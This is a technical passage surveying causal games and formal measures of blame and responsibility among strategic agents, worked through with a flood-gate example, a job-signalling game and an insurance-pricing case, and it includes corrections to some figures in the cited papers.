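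A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs him 1 if he is hard-working and 2 if he is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The payoffs are as follows, with the worker's first:

| | Firm hires | Firm rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard-working, university** | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| **Hard-working, no university** | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
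| **Lazy, university** | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| **Lazy, no university** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

This graph doesn't show how the agents arrive at their strategies. Hammond and colleagues therefore attach a new variable to each of the original ones. The new variable's value is the agent's decision rule if the original is a decision, or the set of numbers that governs the original if it is a chance variable or a payoff, such as the proportion of workers who are hard-working. They call the new variables mechanism variables and the result a mechanised game.

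Arrows between mechanism variables show what an agent takes into account when choosing a decision rule. An arrow is needed only if changing the first variable, with everything else fixed, could change which rules are rational. The firm's best hiring rule depends on the proportion of hard workers, its own payoffs and the worker's rule. The worker's best rule depends on his own payoffs and the firm's rule. Given the firm's rule, it doesn't depend on the firm's payoffs, so no arrow from those payoffs is needed. The proportion of hard workers matters to him only in an extreme case, because if nobody is lazy, any plan for what to do when lazy is as good as any other. Hammond and colleagues prove that, for agents who play best responses, the original graph is enough to find the necessary arrows, without knowing any of the numbers.

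The last part of the model is an assumption about how agents choose. For each decision, a "rationality relation" lists the acceptable decision rules, given the values of the mechanism variables the choice depends on. It is a relation and not a function because an agent may be indifferent between several rules. A rational outcome is a set of strategies that satisfies all these relations. If every agent makes one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. A modeller can substitute a weaker assumption, such as agents accepting any rule whose expected payoff is close to the best, or a stronger one that excludes threats an agent would have no reason to carry out.

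Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. A new igniter on the gas grill, for example, doesn't alter how meat cooks over a given flame. Agents who choose their strategies break this assumption. Suppose the valley's council announces a fine of 3 for leaving a gate shut. A keeper whose gate stays shut now gets −13, while the worst result of opening is −12, so each keeper does better to open whatever the other does. Both open their gates. The council changed only the payoffs, but this changed both keepers' decision rules. A model with fixed equations for A and B would not represent that change.

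### Six questions about one worker

Suppose half of all workers are hard-working and both sides play best responses. The game then has three kinds of equilibrium:

1. Nobody goes to university. The firm hires people without degrees, and it would hire a graduate with some probability q. Any q from 0 to 1 is possible, because no graduates ever apply. The worker expects 5.
2. Lazy workers stay away and hard-working ones go half the time. The firm hires every graduate and hires the others with probability 4/5. The worker expects 4.
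3. Everybody goes. The firm hires graduates, and would hire anyone else with a probability of at most 3/5. The worker expects 5 − 3/2 = 7/2.

The second strategy profile is an equilibrium because hard-working people and the firm are both indifferent between their options. A hard-working person gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going to university and 5 × 4/5 = 4 by not going. One third of the people without degrees are hard-working, so the firm's expected payoff is −1/3 whether it hires or rejects them.

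Hammond and colleagues ask six questions about the worker's expected payoff. They ask for a prediction, the effect of an intervention and a counterfactual, each first about behaviour under strategies already chosen and then about the strategies themselves.

If we see the worker at university, we can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody goes. We then predict an expected payoff for him of either 4, from the second equilibrium, where only hard-working people go, or 7/2, from the third, where everyone goes. If we learn instead that his strategy is always to go, only the third equilibrium remains, so we predict 7/2.

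The effect of an intervention can depend on whether the other agents know about it when they choose their strategies. They know about a pre-policy intervention, so they may adapt to it. A post-policy intervention takes place after they have chosen, so nobody adapts. The distinction does not depend on the order of moves in the game. To compute the answer, one changes the game before solving it if the intervention is pre-policy, and after solving it if the intervention is post-policy.

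Suppose somebody forces the worker to go to university and the firm doesn't know this when it chooses its hiring rule. The forcing doesn't depend on his temperament, so university lowers his payoff by 3/2 on average. If the firm's strategy comes from the second or third equilibrium, it hires him and he gets 7/2. If it comes from the first, he gets 5q − 3/2. Hammond and colleagues give the answer as −3/2 or 7/2, the values for q = 0 and q = 1. But their first equilibrium allows every q in between, so the answer is the whole range from −3/2 to 7/2.

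If a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament, and the firm knows this, a degree is no longer evidence of a worker's temperament. The firm expects 1/2 from hiring any worker and −1/2 from rejecting one, so it hires everyone. The worker is certain to get the job and has a one-in-two chance of going to university, which lowers his payoff by 3/2 on average, so he expects 5 − 3/4 = 17/4. If the firm did not know about the lottery, the same calculation over the three equilibria would give anything from 7/4 to 17/4.

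The lottery also shows why intervening on a strategy differs from observing it. No equilibrium contains a worker who goes half the time regardless of temperament, so conditioning on that strategy leaves no rational outcomes from which to compute an answer. Imposing the strategy instead gives 17/4.

The post-policy counterfactual is the payoff that a worker who did not go to university would have received if he had gone. Observing that he did not go rules out the third equilibrium. The first again gives 5q − 3/2. In the second, two thirds of those who stay away are lazy, so university would have taken 5/3 off this worker's payoff on average, leaving him with 10/3. This lies within the first equilibrium's range, so the answer is again −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues report only 7/2, which does not fit their own list of equilibria.

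In the pre-policy counterfactual, we ask what would have happened if the worker's strategy had been always to go to university, rather than never, and the firm had known this. The firm would have hired graduates, so the worker's expected payoff would have been 7/2.

| | Strategies already chosen | Strategies still open |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | We see him at university: 7/2 or 4 | We learn that he always goes: 7/2 |
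| **Intervention** | Someone secretly makes him go: −3/2 to 7/2 | A lottery that the firm knows about decides: 17/4 |
| **Counterfactual** | He stayed away; if he had gone: −3/2 to 7/2 | He never goes; if the firm had known him always to go: 7/2 |

### Why the answers are sets

Unlike an ordinary causal model, which gives one probability for each query, a causal game gives one for each rational outcome that fits the evidence, because assuming that agents are rational often doesn't determine which equilibrium they play. In the gates example, if Ana's gate is secretly opened, the probability of a flood is 1 if both keepers had meant to leave their gates shut, 0.8 if each had meant to open with probability 0.2, and 0 if both had meant to open. If it is announced that her gate will be open, the probability is 0 in every case, because Ben's only best response is then to open his gate too.

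Given a set of equilibria, one can check whether a claim holds in all of them or in at least one, report the highest and lowest values of a quantity, or assign each equilibrium a probability and take an average. The average is a single figure, but it may depend mostly on the probabilities chosen.

Hammond and colleagues apply the framework to a proposal from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which wanted to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. Insurers would know about the ban before setting prices, so it is a pre-policy intervention. In a model with two insurers, the share of customers who switch can be 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% before the ban, and 0% or 43.2% after it. With equal weight on each possibility, the ban reduces expected switching by 14.4 percentage points. Without weights, one can't say whether switching would rise or fall.

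The model also implies that the ban would leave customers worse off, with one insurer charging everyone £288 and the other £250. But these prices do not seem to be an equilibrium. Switching costs £38, the same as the price difference, so customers of the more expensive insurer who are willing to switch are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they stay, the cheaper insurer would gain by charging £1 less and attracting them. If they leave, the more expensive insurer would gain by charging £1 less and keeping them. The example shows how to pose the question, but its figures are weak evidence about the ban's effects.

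The set of answers can also be empty, because some causal games have no equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any finite game if agents may randomise once over complete plans, but in a causal game an agent normally randomises separately at each decision. Suppose an agent makes two decisions, forgets the first before making the second, needs the two to match, and must also keep an opponent guessing. Any fixed plan is predictable, but independent random choices fail to match at least half the time, which is worse for the agent than a fixed plan. This game has no equilibrium unless the agent can toss a single coin for both decisions. An equilibrium always exists if agents remember their earlier acts and observations, and Hammond and colleagues describe a weaker condition that also guarantees one.

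### Randomised strategies in a counterfactual

To compute a counterfactual, we have to write each randomised decision rule as a deterministic function of some noise and what the agent observes. Infinitely many functions usually fit the same rule, and they can give different answers, as in the two models of Ben's evenings.

Hammond and colleagues propose a standard choice of noise for when we know nothing about how the agent randomises. It contains an independent draw for each combination of a decision rule the agent might use and a situation it might face. The agent's act is the draw for its actual rule and situation. Averaging over the noise gives back the original probabilities.

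For Ben, who opens with probability 0.6 after seeing an open gate and 0.2 after seeing a shut one, the evenings divide like this:

| How Ben behaves that evening | Probability |
|---|---|
| Opens whatever Ana does | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Opens only if Ana does | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Opens only if Ana does not | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Never opens | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

He saw her gate shut and left his shut, which happens only in the second and fourth kinds of evening. Given this, the probability that he would have followed her if she had opened hers is 0.48/0.80 = 0.6, the same as before the observation. It is unchanged because the draws are independent, so what he did on seeing a shut gate is no evidence about what he would have done on seeing an open one.

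This answer is right if Ben tosses a coin each time. It is less plausible if 0.6 summarizes his moods, because if he was too tired to open his gate after seeing hers shut, he would probably have been too tired even if hers had been open. Noise monotonicity, which gave 0.5, allows for that kind of persistence.

Drawing separately for each decision rule has an odder effect. Suppose Ben would have followed Ana on a particular evening, and we ask what he would have done if an announcement had raised his probability of following her from 0.6 to 0.61. The new rule has its own random draw, so the model gives a probability of 0.39 that he would not have followed her, even though the announcement made him keener to. Hammond and colleagues note that other constructions would also reproduce the agents' probabilities, and one in which the rules shared some of the noise would avoid this result.

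### What observed play says about other strategies

A pre-policy counterfactual raises a further difficulty, because the intervention may lead the agents to choose different strategies. We have to decide how much of what we learned from observation about their actual strategies still applies.

After a post-policy intervention, everything we learned about the agents' strategies still holds, because no agent has changed strategy. For pre-policy interventions, Hammond and colleagues discuss two principles. Under the "simplicity principle", we discard everything we learned about strategies and solve the changed game from scratch. Under the "closest possible world principle", we keep every decision rule that the intervention leaves unaffected and recompute only the rest.

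Suppose a third person, Cara, watches the gates and decides whether to sound an evacuation alarm, and neither keeper cares whether she does. Both gates stay shut and the valley floods. It would still have flooded if Cara had been following different instructions, known to everyone beforehand, because the keepers' strategies don't depend on hers. But under the simplicity principle we solve the whole game again, and the solutions include the equilibrium in which both keepers open their gates, so we conclude that the valley might have stayed dry. Under the closest possible world principle, we hold the keepers' strategies fixed and avoid this conclusion.

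An algorithm in the paper's appendix applies the closest possible world principle. It groups decision rules that depend on one another and works through the groups in causal order. A group keeps its actual rules if the intervention does not change its set of rational responses. In the main text, Hammond and colleagues use the simplicity principle, which is easier to compute and closer to earlier work on causal models with cycles. Both principles give the same answers to the questions about the worker.

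It could make a large difference for blame, because we want to know what these particular people would have done. Suppose opening a gate had cost each keeper 1 instead of 2, and both had known it. Keeping both gates shut would still be an equilibrium, and so would opening both. Under the simplicity principle, the probability of a flood could be 1 if both stay shut, 0 if both open, or 0.99 if each keeper opens with probability 0.1. Two people who failed to coordinate when opening cost 2 would quite possibly have failed when it cost 1, but the payoffs don't imply this.

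### Interventions that only some agents see

Hammond and colleagues assume that either everyone or no one knows of an intervention before choosing a strategy. In real cases, often only some agents know. A worker may have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas that the worker doesn't know about. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) allow each agent to know about any subset of the interventions.

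They build every intervention out of four primitive kinds:

- fixing a variable of the original game, by replacing the probabilities that govern it;
- fixing a mechanism variable, by replacing a payoff rule, a chance distribution or the way an agent chooses a decision rule;
- adding a variable to the original game;
- removing a variable from it.

Mishra and colleagues list fixing an original variable separately for convenience, although it is the same as removing the variable and adding a replacement.

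Their first theorem states that this list is sound and complete. They define an intervention as anything that turns the set of probability distributions generated by a game's rational outcomes into another such set. Soundness means that every primitive is an intervention, and completeness means that every intervention is equivalent to some combination of primitives. The theorem doesn't establish which interventions are feasible. They point out that a government can tax workers and firms but is unlikely to be able to change people's temperaments.

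The second theorem deals with partial knowledge. Whatever each agent knows, one can arrange the primitives in a sequence so that every agent chooses a strategy when the game matches that agent's beliefs. The calculation applies the changes that the first group of agents knows about, lets those agents choose, and fixes their strategies. It then applies further changes, or undoes earlier ones, before the next group chooses. Undoing is needed when an agent has been misled, or when two agents each know something the other does not. The order matters because interventions can overwrite each other.

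Suppose the council tells only Ana about the fine of 3 for a shut gate. She opens her gate whatever she expects Ben to do. Ben chooses as he would have in the original game, so the valley floods with probability 1, 0.8 or 0, depending on which original equilibrium his strategy comes from. If the council told both keepers, the probability would certainly be 0.

A reward that only one player knows about can even make the outcome worse. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners get one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets five years. Both therefore defect and serve four years in total. Suppose the game's designer now tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. In the game Alice thinks she is playing, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual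 defection. If she chooses at random between cooperating and defecting while Bob defects, the expected total rises to 4.5 years.

This result depends on what Alice believes about Bob. If she knows that nobody told him about the reward, she can work out that he will defect, so she should defect too and get two years instead of five. She cooperates only if she thinks he has also been told about the reward. Mishra and colleagues specify what each agent knows about the game, but not what each believes the others know.

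They also compare interventions by their worst and best results. Suppose a designer wants workers to be at least as likely to get a job in every equilibrium after a change as in any equilibrium before it. In the original game, the probability of a job is 1 in the first and third equilibria. In the second, it is 1/4 + 3/4 × 4/5 = 0.85, although the paper gives 0.9. Leaving the game alone therefore fails the test. In an imaginary town where everyone is hard-working and everyone knows it, every equilibrium has the firm hiring whoever applies, so moving the game there passes the test.

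Some interventions remove a strategic dependence. If everyone must go to university and the firm knows this, its best hiring rule no longer depends on how the worker would have chosen, so the arrow from his decision rule to the firm's disappears. Mishra and colleagues measure the robustness of such a dependence by the smallest number of original variables one would have to intervene on to break it, whatever the payoffs.

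A promise is another kind of pre-policy intervention, on the decision rule of the agent who makes it. In an example from Letchford and Conitzer, one of the first player's two acts is always better for her than the other, and she gets 2 in the only equilibrium. If she binds herself to the worse act beforehand, the second player responds differently and she gets 3. Ana could similarly commit herself to opening her gate. This would give Ben a reason to open his, and both keepers would get −2 instead of −10. The promise works only if Ben hears it before he chooses and believes it.

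### Beliefs and the choice of equilibrium, 2025 and 2026

Ana believes that Ben opens with probability 0.1, but in the three equilibria he opens with probability 0, 0.2 or 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge an agent by her own epistemic state. Hammond and colleagues instead assume that all the agents know the game, and they suggest that this outside view may suit an arbiter or a system designer. Judging Ana by what she believed requires a game in which agents' beliefs can differ or be wrong.

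Two works move in this direction. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) introduces causal Bayesian games, in which the agents may be uncertain about the causal structure itself. For instance, Ana might not know whether the valley needs both gates open or only one. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) covers beliefs about other agents' beliefs, which the prisoner's dilemma example needed. Multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) are the graphs from which causal games developed.

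Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) take a different approach in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*. They start from an existing structural causal model and derive a concurrent game structure, a standard model in which agents' choices move a system from one state to the next. Each move is an intervention on the agents' variables, and Halpern and Pearl's framework determines its effects. This allows the effects of strategic choices to be studied within the causal model that defines the causes.

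The most direct response to set-valued answers is to add a rule for choosing among equilibria. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) includes such a rule in the definition of the game, states what an observer can see, and solves the system again after each intervention. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (2026) uses these games for counterfactuals. It assumes that the same selection rule applies before and after the intervention, and that each variable strictly increases with its own noise, so we can recover the noise from what we observe.

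With these assumptions, a counterfactual can have a single answer. If the keepers settle on two shut gates whenever that is an equilibrium, the valley would still have flooded when opening cost 1. If they settle on whichever equilibrium is best for both, the valley would have stayed dry, but they would also have opened their gates at the actual cost of 2. The observed flood therefore counts against the second rule. It doesn't prove the first, because the keepers might settle on two shut gates when opening costs 2 and on two open gates when it costs 1. Anyone who claims to know what Ana and Ben would have done must defend a view of how they coordinate, and one evening's flood is little evidence for it.

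## Blame for strategies and coalitions, 2019 onwards

Any claim about how Ben would have responded to Ana depends on assumptions about how he reasons and which equilibrium he expects. Some logicians avoid such assumptions by asking what a group could have guaranteed, whatever everyone else did. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2018) hold that a coalition is to blame for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the coalition had a joint act that would have prevented it.

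Naumov and Tao begin with a shooting in California. A four-year-old boy accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin, and the police arrested her grandfather, a convicted felon, for possessing a gun and for child endangerment. On their account, by possessing the gun, the grandfather made it certain that he would break the law. Nothing he did made the death certain, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away. In earlier logics, by Xu in 1998 and by Broersen, Herzig and Troquard in 2009, agents are responsible for what their acts make unavoidable, which covers the possession charge but not the death.

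In the flood gate example, Ana and Ben are each responsible in Xu's sense, because each shut a gate and so made a flood certain whatever the other did. But neither is to blame alone on Naumov and Tao's definition, because neither could have made sure of preventing the flood without the other's help.

Their definition applies to games in which everyone acts once. A play is a complete list of acts together with an outcome, and the same acts may lead to more than one outcome. The statement B_C φ, "coalition C is to blame for φ", is true in a play if:

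- φ is true in that play;
- there is a list of acts, one for each member of C, such that φ is false in every play in which the members perform those acts.

If Ana opens her gate, the play in which Ben leaves his shut still ends in a flood. The same is true if Ben opens his gate and Ana leaves hers shut. If both open their gates, the only possible play has no flood, so the pair is to blame for the flood.

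The definition uses no probabilities, beliefs or costs. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) adds a degree of blameworthiness, defined as the cost of the sacrifice needed to prevent the outcome. Opening both gates takes 4 units of effort, so the pair's degree would presumably be 4. This degree rises with the cost of prevention, whereas blame in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula falls.

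### What the others actually did

Naumov and Tao prove that every general truth about blame in this sense follows from a short list of axioms. One of these axioms, Fairness, implies that a coalition to blame for the flood in one play is to blame for it in every play with a flood. This would be awkward if Ben had opened his gate and only Ana had left hers shut. The pair would still be to blame, although Ben had done his part. Ana alone would not be to blame, because opening her gate would not have prevented the flood if Ben had stayed at home, even though he didn't.

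Under monotonicity, another of the axioms, if a coalition is to blame, so is every larger coalition that contains it. If Ben could have kept his own cellar dry with sandbags but didn't, then Ben and Ana together are to blame for his wet cellar. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, defend this by pointing to ordinary usage. A headline that blames millennials for the decline of American cheese doesn't imply that no millennial likes it. Counting only the smallest coalitions that could have prevented an outcome would clear Ana of blame for the wet cellar. But it wouldn't change who is to blame when Ben has opened his gate, because the smallest coalition that can guarantee a dry valley is still the pair.

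The alternative is to hold the others' actual strategies fixed. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) uses a notion of passive responsibility that Lorini, Grandi and their colleagues had formalised. An agent is passively responsible for an outcome if it occurred and another strategy of that agent would have prevented it, given what everyone else was doing. The two tests compare as follows:

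| What happened | Could have prevented the flood whatever others did | Could have prevented it given the others' strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Both gates shut | The pair only | Neither keeper alone |
| Only Ana's gate shut | The pair only | Ana |

Passive responsibility gives the natural verdict in the bottom row. However, applying it requires knowing everyone's strategies, a drawback the 2024 paper acknowledges, and these are hard to know when some of the agents are people. Naumov and Tao's test requires knowing only the rules of the game and the outcome.

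A weaker condition, which Naumov and Tao attribute to Lorini and Schwarzentruber, is that the outcome occurred and the agents outside the coalition could not have forced it. The two conditions differ if the valley floods unless exactly one gate is open. Ana then has no act that keeps the valley dry whatever Ben does, so she can be sure of preventing a flood only if she knows what he has done. But Ben can't force a flood either, because Ana has an act that would prevent it whichever act he chooses. So if the valley floods, Ana satisfies Lorini and Schwarzentruber's condition but not Naumov and Tao's.

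When agents act in turn, later agents may know what earlier ones did. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) defines a coalition as strategically responsible, looking back, if at some point in the actual course of play it could have prevented the outcome, given what it knew. Suppose that the valley floods unless Ana and Ben both open their gates, and that Ben sees Ana's gate before he chooses. If she opened hers and he left his shut, he could have prevented the flood by himself once she had acted, so he is responsible on his own. If she left hers shut, neither of them could have prevented the flood alone at any point, but the pair could have done so at the start, so only the pair is responsible.

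### Knowing how to prevent it

An agent may be able to prevent an outcome without knowing how. Naumov and Tao give the example of a truck whose brakes fail as it approaches a junction. The driver of a car can see that the truck won't stop. Only one of slowing down and speeding up will avoid a collision, and which one depends on the truck's exact speed, which she can't judge. She slows down and they collide. Speeding up would have prevented the collision, but it seems wrong to blame her for not doing so.

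They therefore require the preventing acts to work in every initial state that the coalition cannot tell apart from the actual one. The driver has no such act, but a self-driving car that received the truck's speed by radio would have one, so it would be to blame if it slowed down anyway. The coalition need not know that the bad outcome has occurred, since a murderer is to blame even if he never learns that his victim died.

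*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) attributes the same requirement to Yazdanpanah and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019, and to Naumov and Tao. The paper also shows that the requirement needs care when someone acts more than once. In its example, an agent can get the result she wants by taking a first step that will leave her unsure where she is. She seems to know how to get the result, but the obvious formula for knowing a strategy doesn't fit that judgment.

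Naumov and Tao pool the knowledge of a coalition's members, which can be harsh. Suppose Ana must turn her wheel left when the river is high and right when it is low, but only Ben can see the river. Neither knows how to prevent the flood alone, but their pooled information is enough, so the pair is to blame even if they have no telephone. Friedenberg and Halpern's account would treat the missing telephone as a cost of coordinating, which could reduce the pair's blame to almost nothing.

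### Causes as unused strategies

Kerkhove and colleagues connect the power to prevent an outcome with Halpern's definition of a cause. In the structure they derive from a causal model, agents act in the order in which their variables depend on one another. Their example is a car with a distracted driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The detector signals that there is an obstacle ahead, the assistant brakes and the car avoids a collision. If the detector had failed, the assistant would not have braked, so the detector's signal is a but-for cause of the safe outcome, as is the assistant's braking.

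They state as their main result that a group's acts caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to avoid it, provided that the other agents act as prescribed in the causal model. In the gate example, the model has Ben leaving his gate shut, so Ana had no strategy to avoid the flood, but the pair did. This agrees with Halpern's 2015 definition, under which each shut gate is only part of a cause. If Ben had opened his gate, Ana's shut gate would have been the whole cause, and she would have had a strategy to avoid the flood on her own.

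The equivalence is simplest for but-for causes. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, but it was not a but-for cause, because if she had not thrown and Billy had, as the model prescribes, the bottle would still have shattered. For a cause like hers, the equivalence can hold only if we also hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit.

The proviso about the other agents also limits what we can conclude about blame from the result. A driving assistant responds to a signal by a fixed rule, whereas Ben may change his own rule in response to a change in Ana's. Kerkhove and colleagues note that one could add payoffs to their structures and analyse them as games, but they do not do so.

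### The extensions that Hammond and colleagues propose

Causal games already include payoffs and rules that respond to one another. Hammond and colleagues propose four ways of using them to extend the existing definitions of blame and intention:

- **Several agents' utilities.** One could measure the cost of an alternative to any of the agents, instead of only to the agent under judgment.
- **Strategies in place of acts.** One could ask what difference another strategy would have made, with the other agents' strategies fixed.
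- **Pre-policy interventions.** One could ask what difference it would have made if the others had known about the change and adapted to it.
- **Coalitions.** One could ask any of these questions about a group, as Friedenberg and Halpern had begun to do.

They only sketch these extensions, in one paragraph. Their worked example of blame, in an appendix, uses Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula almost unchanged. One robot chooses whether to move quickly, and another patrols exactly when it sees the first moving quickly. Under these strategies, an item breaks with probability 1/3 if the first robot moves quickly and never breaks if it doesn't. The first robot's expected payoff is 2 either way, so the formula makes no reduction for cost and the robot's blameworthiness is 1/3. This is a post-policy calculation because the second robot's rule stays the same, even though that robot would stop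 patrolling if the first slowed down.

The flood-gate example shows what the first two extensions would add. Like Hammond and Belle, Hammond and colleagues count an act's whole effect on the agent's expected payoff as its cost. Opening then costs Ana 1, and her blameworthiness is again 0.09. But her opening would raise Ben's expected payoff by 1, because his effort in opening would no longer be certain to go to waste. If we instead measure cost by the two keepers' combined payoff, opening costs nothing and her blameworthiness is 0.1. The difference is small here, but it could be large if the burden of preventing a harm fell mostly on somebody other than the agent.

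Judging strategies instead of acts matters when an agent has information. Suppose that Ben always opens, the river is high one night in ten, and the valley can flood only then. Ana can see the river from her window, but her rule is never to open. Always opening would cut the probability of a flood by 0.1 and take 2 units of effort, so her blameworthiness compared with that alternative is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Opening only when the river is high would cut the probability by the same amount but take 0.2 units on average, which gives 0.098. Her blameworthiness for the rule is the larger figure, which comes from a strategy that depends on what she sees.

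### If Ana had announced her rule

Hammond and colleagues give no formula for blame under pre-policy interventions. The one used here is a construction that follows their sketch. Let s be the strategies actually in use and let r′ be a different rule for the agent under judgment. For a post-policy change, s′ is the same as s except that the agent follows r′. For a pre-policy change, s′ is a rational outcome of the game in which everyone knows that the agent follows r′. In both cases, the difference is

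δ = max(0, Pr(φ under s) − Pr(φ under s′))

If the changed game has several rational outcomes, δ has a value for each.

In the initial equilibrium, both gates stay shut and the valley is certain to flood. If Ana opens her gate without warning, Ben's stays shut and the valley still floods, so δ is 0. Ben gains by opening his gate whenever the probability that Ana opens hers is above 0.2. If she announces beforehand that she will open with probability 0.5, he therefore opens his, the valley floods only when she doesn't open hers, and δ is 0.5. If she announces that she will always open, he opens too and δ is 1. If she announces a probability below 0.2, he keeps his gate shut and δ is 0.

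The result also depends on which equilibrium the keepers were in:

| Strategies actually in use | Probability of a flood | δ if Ana always opens, unannounced | δ if she announces opening half the time | δ if she announces always opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both leave their gates shut | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each opens with probability 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Both open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

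In the middle row, both gates open with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and if Ana opened hers without announcing it, the probability of a flood would fall from 0.96 to 0.8.

These figures leave out effort. With N = 10 and only effort counted as a cost, the announcement of always opening gives 0.8 instead of 1 in the top row. If we count Ana's whole payoff, as Hammond and colleagues do, the figure stays at 1, because the announcement would have raised her payoff from −10 to −2.

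Ben has reason to believe Ana if she promises always to open her gate. If he opens his, she does better by opening hers, so she would want to keep her word. If she meant to leave her gate shut, she would lose 10 whatever he did, so she would gain nothing by deceiving him. The announced rule of opening half the time is less believable, because once Ben had decided to open, Ana would do better to open every time. She would need some way to commit herself to following the coin. It seems fair to compare her conduct only with rules she could have convinced Ben she would follow.

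Her own beliefs matter too. If she thought there was an even chance that Ben would hear and believe her, and that otherwise he would stay at home, then by her own estimate the announcement would have reduced the probability of a flood by 0.5.

### Dividing blame between agents who respond

When both gates stay shut, Ben, like Ana, could have announced that he would open his gate. She would have opened hers in response, and the valley would have stayed dry. Each keeper therefore scores 1. The pair also scores 1, because the most they could have done together was prevent the flood. The individual scores add up to 2, and the Shapley value reduces them to 1/2 each.

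If no announcement were possible, each keeper would score 0 and the pair 1, and the Shapley value would again be 1/2 each. The Shapley value is therefore the same whether each keeper could have saved the valley alone by making an announcement or the two could only have saved it together. Anyone who thinks the keepers are more to blame in the first case has to compare the undivided scores.

The shares change if only one keeper responds to the other. Suppose that Ana settles on her rule without regard to Ben's, and he learns her rule and chooses his best response. Her announcement that she will always open would still prevent the flood. An announcement from him would do nothing, because her gate would stay shut. There are four cases:

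| Who responds to the other's announced rule | Ana's score | Ben's score | Pair's score | Ana's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When only Ben responds, Ana adds 1 whether she joins first or second, and Ben adds nothing in either order. This seems right if Ana could have chosen differently and Ben couldn't have changed her choice. It means a keeper who never responds takes all the blame when the other keeper responds. But if neither responds, they share the blame equally again, so Ben could halve Ana's blame by no longer responding to her.

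*Blameworthiness in Security Games* (2019) studies a similar one-sided relation, in which an attacker knows the defender's strategy but not the reverse. In these games, unlike in ordinary strategic games, any statement about the defender's blame can be expressed in terms of the attacker's blame and what is necessarily true. Roughly, a defender could have prevented an attack if there is some possible play in which the attack fails and the attacker could not have made it succeed. The paper keeps the stricter test of power, so a defence counts only if it would have stopped every attack. Ana's score of 1 rests on a weaker test, since her open gate saves the valley only because Ben, choosing rationally, opens his.

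### Is it Ana's fault that Ben stayed at home?

Hammond and colleagues suggest that if a change to one agent's rule leaves another with no rational response except a harmful one, the first agent seems at least somewhat to blame. They add that the matter is more complicated when the agents' rules depend on each other.

Suppose both keepers have been opening their gates every night, and Ana decides to open hers only one night in ten. If she doesn't tell Ben, he keeps opening his, and the probability of a flood rises from 0 to 0.9. If she tells him, he stops, because his effort would nearly always be wasted, and the probability rises to 1. The pre-policy measure assigns her blame of 1 if she tells him, and the post-policy measure assigns her 0.9 if she doesn't. The extra 0.1 comes entirely through Ben's decision to stay at home.

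Warning her colleague Ben makes Ana more to blame for the flood, because the warning makes things slightly worse for the people in the valley. This seems odd, since the warning also saves Ben from an expected loss of 1. One can keep both judgments by treating the benefit to Ben separately, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do with different outcomes.

Ben also bears some blame, because once Ana had told him her new rule, he could still have kept the valley dry one night in ten by opening. If his rule responds to hers but not the reverse, Ana alone could have kept the valley dry with probability 1, Ben alone with probability 0.1, and the two together with probability 1. The Shapley shares are therefore 0.95 for Ana and 0.05 for Ben. This division gives some weight to Ben's choice but does not excuse Ana, who could foresee his response.

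A stronger reason not to excuse rational responses is that "rational" refers only to the agent's own payoffs. Suppose both keepers have been opening their gates. A speculator wants the valley flooded and privately offers Ben 9 to leave his shut. With Ana's gate open, Ben gets −2 by opening his and −10 + 9 = −1 by taking the money, so he takes it. Without the offer, the valley would have stayed dry, so the speculator's δ is 1. Ben could have kept the valley dry by refusing, so his δ is also 1. Most people would probably blame both fully, and splitting the blame seems no better here than it did with the ten bystanders.

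If the offer is public, a post-policy measure assigns Ben no blame. Ana can work out that he will take the money, so she leaves her gate shut too. Opening his gate would then have achieved nothing, so his δ falls to 0. This is plainly the wrong result, since she stayed at home only because of what he was going to do. Under the pre-policy measure his δ is 1 again, because if he had made it known that he would refuse the money, Ana would have opened her gate and the valley would have stayed dry. This is perhaps the best argument for the third extension, which also requires keeping track of who knows what. The framework of Mishra and colleagues allows this.

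Neither measure distinguishes a bribe from a threat. Suppose that instead of offering Ben 9, the speculator threatens to do him 9 worth of damage if he opens his gate. With Ana's gate open, Ben now gets −10 by leaving his shut and −2 − 9 = −11 by opening it. In both versions, doing the right thing would leave him 1 worse off than giving in. If we count his whole payoff as the cost, with N = 10, his blameworthiness is 0.9 either way. Yet people would surely judge a threatened man less harshly than a bribed one. A modeller could get that result by counting the damage as a cost and ignoring the lost bribe, but would then be making the moral judgment before applying the formula.

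### Which equilibrium, and which coalitions

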